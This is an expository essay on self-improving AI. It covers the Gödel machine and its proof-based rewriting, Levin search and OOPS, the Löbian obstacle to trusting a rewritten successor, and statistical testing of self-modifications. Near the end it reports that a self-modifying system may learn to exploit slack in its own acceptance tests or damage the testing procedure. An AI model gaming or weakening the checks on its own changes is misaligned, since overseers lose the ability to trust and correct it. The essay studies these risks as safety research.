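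Since both readers begin as copies of the model, a system could in principle study itself this way without being good at introspection. But the descriptions cover only what a model is thinking at a particular moment. A program would still have to find out which weights produced the thought before it could edit them.

Ordinary training predicts the effect of changes to the weights in a limited way. For each weight, it calculates how quickly the network's error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. If the rate for one weight is 0.02, raising the weight by 0.001 should increase the error by about 0.00002, so training lowers the weight. It does this for billions of weights at once, without using any information about what they represent. The prediction is accurate only for small changes and covers only the error on the training examples, so it doesn't show whether the same change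 makes the model worse at something those examples don't measure.

A program can make larger changes by trial, altering itself, testing the new version and keeping it if the score improves. Understanding mainly makes this faster. If one random edit in 1,000 helps and each test takes an hour, an improvement takes about 1,000 hours on average. If the program understood itself well enough that one edit in ten helped, it would need only ten hours. Turing expected a human experimenter to have the same advantage over evolution. Trial without understanding depends heavily on the quality of the test, because nothing else will reveal a harmful change.

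An AI that is grown through training can try to improve itself in much the same way its makers do, by editing the training program, choosing different data and growing a successor. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to rewrite a design it understood down to the machine code, but a language model that follows this route changes only the training program and data. The new weights would be as unfamiliar to it as its own, so it would have to examine the successor to find out what it had made.

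## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will leave it better off. He revised the design until December 2006. With this design, the claim that a seed AI can change itself soundly becomes exact enough to check.

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula of arithmetic that amounts to "this formula has no proof". His construction showed that mathematics can contain exact statements about its own proofs. A Gödel machine depends on this because it has to prove theorems about the program that is doing the proving. Schmidhuber has explained that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software, and that it still cannot compute anything other computers cannot.

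### The machine and its goal

A Gödel machine runs in steps numbered from 1 to T, the last step it runs. Its builders may not know T in advance. At each step, the contents of its memory form a string of 0s and 1s called the state, s. The hardware applies a fixed rule that computes the next state from the current one and the state of the surroundings (Env).

Four parts of the string have names:

- *time* is a clock, which the hardware raises by one at every step.
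- *x* holds the latest input from the environment.
- *y* holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot.
- *p* is the machine's program.

At step 1 the program, p(1), has two main parts that run side by side. The problem solver, e(1), deals with the environment. It can be any existing program, even a poor one, such as a standard learning program that steers a robot by trial and error. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

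The builders also supply a utility function, which measures how much reward the machine can expect from now on:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, a number in the machine's input. E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, given the current state and surroundings listed after the bar. The probabilities come from μ, the rule by which the environment reacts to the machine. The builders may know only that μ belongs to a set M of possible rules.

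Suppose a robot has reached step 998 of a life of 1,000 steps and has a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1 at each step. Three steps remain, so its utility is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Rewards already collected do not count. A program that could keep the robot running for ten more steps would raise the utility to 11.7, so the formula favors programs that prolong the robot's life. Builders who want something else can change the formula, for example to measure reward per hour, or the worst case instead of the average.

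### What the axioms describe

A proof about the machine's future needs premises, which the builders store in p(1) as axioms. Schmidhuber lists what they have to cover:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the state. One sample axiom describes the counter that points to the next instruction. It rises by one at every step unless a particular bit signals a jump.
- **Rewards and costs:** what each input is worth and what each action costs. In another sample, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
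- **Environment:** what the builders assume about future inputs. They might assume only that some computable rule produces the inputs, or they might be able to predict every input exactly.
- **The initial program:** the contents of the memory at step 1, including the axioms themselves.
- **Utility:** the formula for u.
- **General mathematics:** arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.

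A program can contain this full description of itself for the same reason that the two lines of Python in the previous section can print themselves.

The search procedure takes only a few lines, so most of the core's length would probably be in the axioms and in whatever solver the builders choose. Schmidhuber calls the design conceptually very simple, but he gives only samples of the axioms and does not estimate how long a finished core would be.

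### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. This is often better than trying every proof in order of length, because a short program can write a long proof. A technique can use six special instructions, which let it copy an axiom into the proof, derive a new line from two earlier ones by a rule of logic, delete a line to free memory, record part of the machine's current state as a fact, propose a rewrite, or check whether the search has succeeded. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the machine does not have to verify the finished proof separately.

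The loop works like this:

1. The searcher starts a proof technique with an empty proof.
2. The technique copies axioms and derives theorems from them.
3. It stores a candidate rewrite, itself a program, in a variable called *switchprog*.
4. The instruction *check()* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which states that switching would be worthwhile.
5. If it is, and there is enough time left to act on it, *check()* sets a variable called *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits for the moment given in the theorem, and runs *switchprog*. Otherwise the search continues.

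For a moment t₁, the target theorem is

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The left side is the expected reward if the machine runs *switchprog* at t₁, and the right side is the expected reward if it leaves p unchanged. The moment t₁ is in the future because checking takes time, and a theorem about the present would be out of date before the machine could use it.

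Reading the machine's own memory requires care for a similar reason. The counter that points to the next instruction changes many times while a program is reading it. So the instruction that records facts first checks whether the chosen part of memory might change during the reading, and records nothing if it might. Each recorded fact has a time stamp. In Schmidhuber's example, a reading that begins at step 7,770,000 produces a fact about step 7,775,555.

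*Switchprog* can rewrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, but not the parts of memory that belong to the hardware, such as the clock. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if the switch is better under the old one. Switching to a function that gives enormous rewards for nothing would be worthless under the present one, so the machine cannot do it.

In Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite might only change how the processor divides its time between the solver and the searcher, or make the solver run experiments to learn more about its surroundings. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. In a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, a machine might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. This last case shows that the machine improves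 only by the standard of its utility function, so it becomes more intelligent only when that brings more reward.

### When a switch pays

Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward per task, and a task takes 100 steps, 40 of them in a slow subroutine. The searcher has a candidate rewrite that would halve the subroutine's time, so that a task would take 80 steps. Installing it takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine does no tasks. To keep the sums simple, assume that the machine does no more searching afterwards, whether it switches or not. With R steps of life left, it will complete

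R ÷ 100 tasks if it leaves the program alone, or
(R − 10,000) ÷ 80 tasks if it switches.

The two totals are equal at R = 50,000. If more than 50,000 steps remain at t₁, the target theorem is true, and axioms about how long each instruction takes should be enough to prove it. With a million steps left, switching raises the total from 10,000 tasks to 12,375.

Now suppose that the search for this proof took a million steps, with the solver idle. The target theorem doesn't count these steps, because they are gone whether or not the machine switches. But they matter to anyone deciding whether to build the machine. Over a life of N steps, a plain solver would complete N ÷ 100 tasks, and the Gödel machine would complete (N − 1,010,000) ÷ 80. The Gödel machine does better only if N exceeds 5,050,000. With a life of two million steps, it would be right to switch when it found the proof, but it would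 finish only 12,375 tasks, compared with 20,000 for the plain solver.

A proof does not always need exact utilities, since it only has to show which one is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility.

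### The Global Optimality Theorem

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds can miss a much better one. Suppose the machine above has a million steps left, and that after another 20,000 steps of searching it would find a second rewrite, which cuts a task to 50 steps and also takes 10,000 steps to install. Waiting for it yields

(1,000,000 − 30,000) ÷ 50 = 19,400 tasks.

If the first rewrite would delete the searcher, switching to it now yields only 12,375, so the machine should wait, even though that rewrite is better than the current program as it stands.

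The target theorem takes this into account, because leaving p as it is includes everything p would go on to do, such as finding and installing better rewrites. The right side of the inequality is therefore 19,400, and the theorem is false for the first rewrite. It would be false even if the first rewrite kept the searcher, because installing it would delay the second and reduce the total to 19,200.

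Schmidhuber turns this observation into his Global Optimality Theorem. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already compares these two options. A rewrite that would lead to harmful rewrites later has a lower utility now, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof that it is improving its ability to improve.

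In the theorem, "globally optimal" is relative only to what the current searcher would go on to find, so there may be a far better program that the searcher would never reach. The axioms must also be true, since consistency is not enough. An axiom that a robot's battery lasts ten hours can be consistent with the others even if the battery lasts only two, and the machine could then prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

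The theorem also makes big changes hard to justify. Before switching, the machine has to prove that the new program will do better than anything the old one might have achieved, including through discoveries that nobody can predict. This is easier if the rewrite leaves most of the program intact. A searcher that runs twice as fast, for example, should find whatever the old one would have found, only sooner, but a completely new design might not. Schmidhuber expected that limited rewrites would often be easier to prove useful than total ones, and that in many cases the machine would only speed up parts of its searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. The proof requirement therefore favours careful optimisation over the sweeping redesigns that Yudkowsky expected of a seed AI.

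### Levin's search and its hidden constant

All of this depends on finding a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher adapts universal search, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes how the method assigns every possible program q a probability P(q), usually higher for shorter programs. The method then sets a time limit and runs each program for a fraction P(q) of that time, doubling the limit until some program solves the problem.

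For example, in a language with 16 instructions, each additional instruction might divide a program's probability by 16. A program of five instructions then has a probability of 1/16⁵, or 2⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,024 steps (2¹⁰) to solve the problem, it gets enough time once the limit reaches 2³⁰. Including the earlier rounds, the search takes at most about 2³¹ steps, or 2.1 billion. This is about two million times as long as running the right program directly, but the search doesn't require anyone to know in advance which program is right.

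For a harder problem of the same kind, the program might need a million steps, but the search would still take only about two million times as long as the program itself. Because this factor stays the same, computer scientists say that universal search has the optimal order of complexity, written in O() notation, which ignores constant factors however large. In this example, a program of ten instructions would raise the factor to about two trillion, and one of 50 instructions to more than 10⁶⁰. Levin himself joked that only "math nerds" would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite. Schmidhuber writes that the constants in such methods are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

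The Gödel machine's first searcher runs proof techniques in the same way and has the same kind of constant. Unlike universal search, it can improve. The machine's utility function counts actual time steps, so a proof that some change would make the searcher a thousand times faster may be enough to justify the change. But the machine has to find its first useful proof with the slow searcher. If that takes longer than the machine's lifetime, it never improves, and the Global Optimality Theorem never applies.

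Levin's search cannot handle the general goal of a Gödel machine, because it recognises a good program by running it and checking the answer. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the machine's lifetime, a full test of one program would take up all of it. With a proof, the machine can predict the result of such a test without running it.

### Hutter's fixed searcher

Marcus Hutter, who worked in Schmidhuber's group, had already used proofs to choose programs. His method, HSEARCH, takes a precisely defined problem, such as finding the prime factors of a number, and searches for proofs that some program always solves it correctly within a certain time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best proven time limit so far. HSEARCH takes less than 5 times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, plus a fixed delay for the proof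 search. The factor can be brought as close to 1 as one likes, but the delay may be enormous.

Another of Hutter's programs, AIXI(t,l), collects rewards from an environment. Before it acts, it examines every proof up to a chosen length L, which takes computation proportional to L × 2^L. Even when L is only 100 bits, this product is about 1.3 × 10³².

In both designs the proof searcher is fixed, so neither can reduce these delays. Schmidhuber suggests using AIXI(t,l) as the initial solver of a Gödel machine in a world where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. On its own, AIXI(t,l) would go through its whole set-up phase before earning any reward. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever. Being able to rewrite everything clearly helps in such an easy world, though Schmidhuber chose the world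 and the axioms so that the proof would be short.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber did run experiments with a related method, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS. Levin's search starts from scratch with each new problem, while OOPS takes a series of problems and saves every program that solves one. It then spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on fresh ones, which can also copy and edit the saved code. The beginning of a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, which changes how the search continues.

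Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle consists of a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 disks require

2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 moves.

A search through individual moves can't realistically find a solution this long. But a very short recursive program can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it.

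OOPS first learned something about recursion from easier tasks. It had to write a given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, such as 111222, for every number up to 30. It found a general program for this in about 0.3 days on an ordinary personal computer. Within a few more days, it also found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for up to 30 disks. Earlier learning programs and planners tended to fail with far fewer disks. OOPS reused part of its first solution to change the probabilities of later instructions, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

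This is evidence that a program can use what it has learned to improve its own search. But Schmidhuber chose the first series of tasks to teach a skill needed for the second, and he gave the program some instructions specific to the puzzle. OOPS also found its solutions by running programs and checking the results, without proving anything about its own future. It could serve as part of a Gödel machine's proof searcher, reusing techniques that had produced one useful proof to look for the next.

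### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine. Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. If one of these statements is that a certain rewrite would help, the machine will never make that rewrite, however much time it has. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. A real machine also has to ignore every rewrite whose proof is too long for its memory or its remaining lifetime, and this limit is likely to matter much more in practice.

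Schmidhuber's defence is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. This is not very convincing, because people improve things without proof all the time. An engineer who cannot prove that a new version of a program is better can run both versions for a week and keep the faster one. Schmidhuber's group had used a similar method in the 1990s. Its "success-story algorithm" let a learning program modify itself, measured how quickly it earned reward afterwards, and undid changes that had not led to a lasting improvement. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measurement does not necessarily lead to the best changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 nevertheless returned to testing changes instead of proving that they are useful.

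The environment axioms may be the biggest practical difficulty. If the builders assume only that the world follows some computable rule, it will be hard to prove that a new way of steering a robot will bring more reward. Stronger axioms would allow more proofs, but they are more likely to be wrong. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine can reason about uncertain outcomes as people do in scientific papers. He also suggests treating the hardware as fallible, so that every theorem would hold only with a certain probability. Both measures are sensible, but someone still has to supply probabilities that are roughly right.

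Some rewrites are easy to prove useful and others are hard. To prove that a faster sorting routine produces the same output as the old one, the machine needs only a description of the code and the hardware, which people can give exactly. To prove that a rewrite would make a chatbot give better medical advice, it would also need axioms about patients, diseases and what counts as better advice, and nobody has these. The design is therefore most promising for speeding up a program whose behaviour should stay the same.

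Schmidhuber also answered the objection that automated theorem proving was too difficult. When he wrote, programs generally needed human help at crucial points to prove anything substantial. The objection is much weaker now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. A better prover would shorten the search, but it would not supply missing axioms or correct false ones.

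Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, raises a more basic objection in his notes on the design. If a Gödel machine would solve the problem of general intelligence, he argues, then building one must be at least as hard as building general intelligence, and the hard part is the proof searcher. He writes that assuming a searcher can work out expected utilities "almost feels like cheating". This is a little unfair to Schmidhuber, who does specify a searcher that would find any available proof given enough time. But the objection holds for a machine with a realistic lifetime, which would need a very capable prover from the start. Its core might be short, but it would already have to be intelligent.

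### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, tried to turn the design into a working program. He and Schmidhuber published a revised specification in the proceedings of the 2011 Artificial General Intelligence conference. As far as they knew, nobody had fully implemented the machine before.

They found that the original formulas were awkward to program. The utility function added up rewards over future time steps without specifying how the machine should represent those steps. The target theorem left the connection between *switchbit* and *switchprog* unclear. It was also unclear where in the state to store the model of the environment, the expected lifetime and the reward function.

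Their solution used continuations, a standard way in programming languages to represent what a running program will do next. For a chess program, the continuation might be "score the remaining moves, choose the best, send it to the opponent". The new target theorem compares two continuations. In one, the machine waits until a certain time and then runs *switchprog*; in the other, it carries on as usual. The comparison uses the machine's present utility function, even if *switchprog* would install a different one.

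The revised theorem allows two ways of searching. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. Or it can start with a promising candidate, perhaps one produced by compiler optimisation methods, and copy its own state to test it safely. It then runs the copy with and without the candidate until it can show which is better or runs out of time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also pointed out that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is only a small burden, since a computer twice as fast makes up for a searcher that takes half the processor's time. They warned, however, that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a poor program.

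The next problem was to let a program inspect and change itself while it runs. Most modern languages prevent this because people find self-modifying code very hard to follow. In a chapter of *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), edited by Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a small language that allows it. The obstacle is a possible regress, because a program that can change everything about itself should also be able to change the interpreter that runs it, then whatever runs the interpreter, and so on. Earlier researchers had pictured this as an infinite tower. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber used only one interpreter, made of a few small, fixed functions.

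Their language stores the program, the values of its variables and its continuation as linked pairs, so a program that can edit pairs can edit all three. A basic step took about 20 nanoseconds on a typical PC of 2009, which gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to pause, inspect itself and make a change. The specification also fixes how much memory each basic function uses, which should make proofs about programs easier.

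Steunebrink discussed the project with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an October 2013 interview titled *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He thought the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time had been solved. His self-reflective system, Sleight, let a running program read and change its own code, variables and continuation. A program could easily cripple itself this way, but it could not crash the virtual machine that ran it.

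The Gödel machine itself was unfinished. Steunebrink was still writing a description of the system's basic rules that a program inside the system could use, the equivalent of the 2003 hardware axioms. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that has limited time and memory and includes the prover. He also mentioned possible theoretical hurdles such as Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. None of the three accounts, from 2011 to 2013, reports a rewrite that the machine had proved useful. The project had given a program access to its own workings, but it had not yet reached the proof-based rewriting that distinguishes a Gödel machine from other self-modifying programs.

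Steunebrink did not expect anyone to write a Gödel machine, start it and wait for a superintelligence. He was also working on AERA, a different system meant to grow from a small initial program. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting such systems, much as schools do with children, a process he called "the raising of the machines".

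## Can a program trust its rewritten self?

It is much easier for a program to approve a faster sorting routine than a successor that will make decisions and rewrite itself based on proofs nobody has found yet. The old program can't check those proofs one by one, so it needs a general reason to trust whatever the successor proves. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, severely limits the reasons it can have.

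Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that if a program could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. A chess player who could predict a grandmaster's every move could play just as well. But a weak player can still be confident that the grandmaster will win, and a self-improving program would need similarly abstract reasons to trust its successor.

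### A program that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) made the problem exact with a simple design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The program has a default action. A "suggester", clever but not fully trusted, may propose a different action along with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the program checks the proof and finds it valid, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default. This design is very close to a Gödel machine.

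Suppose such a program controls the gate of a dam, and its default is to leave the gate alone. It is considering replacing itself with a version whose suggester works a hundred times faster. The natural argument for the change is short:

1. Tomorrow the new version will either leave the gate alone or move it after finding a proof that moving it is at least as good.
2. If the new version finds such a proof, moving the gate really is at least as good.
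3. Either way, the result will be at least as good as leaving the gate alone.

The old program can establish the first line by reading the new version's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second line is difficult because it assumes that whatever the new version proves is true. People who trust the axioms will accept this, but the program has to derive it from the axioms.

The program can't simply leave the line out. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, so a successor with such axioms could prove that any action achieves its goal, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. The dam's new controller might "prove" that it should open the gate fully during a flood.

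### Löb's theorem

Call the program's axioms and rules of logic the theory T, and assume that T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the same claim expressed as a formula inside T. The logician Martin Löb proved that

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P.

For example, P could be "7 is an even number". By Löb's theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even", it also proves that 7 is even. The statement seems harmless because a sensible theory will never prove that 7 is even.

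The proof uses Gödel's technique to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then P."

1. Suppose that T proves S. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so T also proves the statement "T proves S".
2. S and "T proves S" together give P, so T proves P.
3. T is strong enough to formalise the two steps above, so it proves "If T proves S, then T proves P."
4. By assumption, T also proves "If T proves P, then P." Joining the two statements gives "If T proves S, then P."
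5. That is the sentence S, so T proves S.
6. T therefore also proves "T proves S", and with step 4 this gives P.

The argument holds for any statement P. If P is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove that statement.

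### Why the successor cannot use the same theory

If the dam's new controller uses the same theory T as the old one, the second line of the argument requires T to prove, for every action and every situation, "if T proves that the action is at least as good as the default, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the default in every situation. The program could therefore prove that no action is worse than leaving the gate alone, and could justify opening it in a flood.

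A consistent program therefore can't use this argument to approve a copy of itself with a faster suggester, even if the change looks obviously safe to its builders. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its essential design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

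The obstacle has one benefit, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the procrastination paradox. A program's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the program waits. Its next version is in the same position and also waits, so the button never gets pressed.

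A program that could fully trust its later proofs would accept this reasoning. A program limited to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove this way that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The paradox requires very little formal logic, just a program that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, so it can still arise in designs that avoid Löb's theorem.

### Three generations of weaker theories

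The simplest way to get the dam's program past the obstacle is to give its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁. A program that starts with T₂ can then approve two rewrites:

| Generation | Theory it uses | Theories it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
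| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | none in the series |

The third program works as well as its theory allows, but it can't use the argument again.

The descent follows from the meaning of full trust. If T fully trusts another theory T′, then T proves "if T′ proves P, then P" for every P. So whenever T′ proves something, T can check that proof and reach the same conclusion. T also proves that T′ is consistent, which T′ can't prove about itself unless it is inconsistent. T therefore proves everything T′ does and at least one more statement. A program of this kind might approve a successor that finds the same theorems faster, but it could not fully endorse one that adopted a powerful new axiom.

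Fallenstein and Soares use an example that starts at T₇ and allows seven rewrites, and they did not find it very satisfactory. But the builders could start much higher. If they started at level 10¹⁸ and the program used up one level every microsecond, it would last more than 30,000 years. The higher levels do not require ever bolder assumptions either, because one additional axiom, which set theorists commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent, is enough to show that every theory in the series is consistent.

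A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had twelve experts assess recent MIRI papers, made much the same suggestion. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that finite depth helps in a sense, but replied that MIRI had no program that would work once someone chose a large enough number of levels. MIRI studied the obstacle because the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle a reasoner that reasons about itself, and it hoped to learn why. This is a fair reason to do the research, but it also means running out of levels is mainly a problem for the theory.

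### Other ways round the obstacle

Fallenstein found an infinite series of true theories in which each one proves that the next can be trusted, so a program can keep rewriting itself without running out of theories. But the trust covers only claims that something holds at every time, where a computer can check each time separately. "At every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" can be such a claim if the environment is computable.

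A comparison of total future rewards does not have this form at first, because each total is a sum of infinitely many terms. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by giving later rewards less weight. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step makes up at most 1/1,024 of the total. The program can therefore replace one claim about an infinite future with many claims about finite stretches of it, each with a known margin of error.

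*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to the tiling paper, calls that paper's constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavour. It considers an alternative in which the successor may only look for proofs, and the original program checks each one before doing anything. The original then doesn't have to trust the successor in general, but it has to stay in charge, so its speed limits the whole system. The paper also proposes its own solution, which works with what a reasoner may assert, but describes this as harder to arrange when the successor can act.

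A program that keeps a checker in place also can't rewrite all of itself. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because whatever part makes a change has to stay unmodified at least until the change is complete.

Another approach changes the logic. Löb's proof needs self-referential sentences and a few basic rules about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief contain those rules, so they become inconsistent when an agent can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this. Their account of knowledge or belief is weaker than the usual one but still defensible.

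Probabilities seem a more natural solution, since people usually trust their own reasoning without proving that it is sound. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox recurs in that system in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, a reasoner that has seen many digits of pi, and knows no faster way to compute them, should consider 5 and 3 equally likely for a distant digit. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. If all it knows about a claim is that it will later be at least 70% confident in it, it should be at least about 70% confident now. But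 this trust is guaranteed only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Soares wrote that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms at that stage.

Trusting one's own later beliefs also doesn't settle when to trust a different reasoner. Abram Demski, who works on this question, describes his current project on his page for MATS, a research mentoring programme. He uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress by AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

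Demski has also worked with Hsia and Rapoport on a tiling theorem, which assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, examines what happens if the agent is slightly wrong about what its later self will choose. The error carries over into the final guarantee without growing, but it remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

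There has been less progress with working software. MIRI researchers wrote a version of self-reference for HOL, a theorem prover, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers noted that nobody had yet tried it on a self-updating program. Soares reported in September 2016 that follow-up work was slow because HOL needed further development.

### Whether the Gödel machine meets the obstacle

According to Fallenstein and Soares, a Gödel machine has a problem when rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, because it can't prove those axioms consistent. It could limit itself to successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

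The machine also has trouble judging what would happen if it left its program alone. To switch, it has to prove that switching is better than keeping its current program, which would go on accepting proofs. If its axioms were inconsistent, it might later prove that it should adopt almost any program, which by luck could be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite now is strictly better than waiting. Christiano raises a similar worry in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, asking why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should even consider its continued existence valuable.

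This makes one of Schmidhuber's easiest cases look harder. A rewrite that doubles the proof searcher's speed lets the machine find later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they are, the machine would have to trust proofs it has not yet found.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem still holds despite the objection, because it covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. The risk is that the machine will make hardly any, though Fallenstein and Soares do not quite show that it can make none. If the machine's remaining lifetime is finite and it can predict all its inputs, a proof could in principle follow every step that the old and new programs would take. But finding such a proof would usually take longer than the machine's remaining lifetime.

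### Trusting tests instead of proofs

Developers usually rely on tests rather than proofs. Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected advanced AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic where it helps, and another thought developers were unlikely to understand practical systems well enough to prove much about them. The second prediction has held up well for foundation models.

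Soares agreed with most of this. He also expected principled probabilistic reasoning to escape the problem, but thought someone had to work out how. He argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests one form such reasoning might take. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove that every finite set of its axioms is provably consistent. A reasoner that estimates instead of proving could treat this as strong evidence that ZFC is consistent, and revise its estimate if a contradiction turned up.

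A more practical reply to the reviewers is that small risks add up. Suppose that tests let through a harmful change in 0.1% of rewrites, and that the rewrites are independent. The chance that a program gets through 1,000 of them without a harmful change is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one is about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100,000. It would take about 300,000 rewrites without a single harmful one to establish such a low rate with 95% confidence, and by then the program would be far past its thousandth rewrite.

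Real rewrites are not independent. If later tests catch and reverse nine out of ten harmful changes before they do damage, the chance of a lasting one falls from 63% to about 10%. A change that damages the testing procedure makes every later mistake more likely to get through. Proofs do not accumulate errors in this way as long as the axioms are true, but a single false axiom can affect every rewrite that relies on it.

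Statisticians can also limit the total risk by making the standard stricter as the changes accumulate. If the builders will accept a 5% chance of ever adopting a useless or harmful change, they can allow the k-th test an error rate of 5% ÷ [k(k + 1)]. The first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8%, and the thousandth about one in 20 million. However many tests follow, the rates never add up to more than 5%. The thousandth test needs only about five times as much data as the first to detect an improvement of the same size. But later improvements may be smaller, and halving the size of an improvement roughly quadruples the data needed.

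*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a self-improving system built on this principle. One part proposes changes, and a separate test must confirm each one. The tests share an overall error budget, so if each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level the user sets. The demonstration showed that the procedure can run and adopt changes, but it was short and drew on a limited pool of changes, so it did not check the error rate over a long series.

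Self-modification makes it hard to keep the tests valid. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that the system proposing the changes may learn to exploit any slack in the test. A change can also alter the test conditions, for instance by leading the agent into situations the old version never met. The paper's method corrects for this shift and rejects a change when the result is uncertain. Its tests remain valid even if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops when they seem good enough. Each statistical part has a published guarantee, but there is no proof that the combination is safe when the agent proposes its own changes. The changes are also modest, since a frozen language model adjusts three settings of its scaffold, such as the number of steps it may take.

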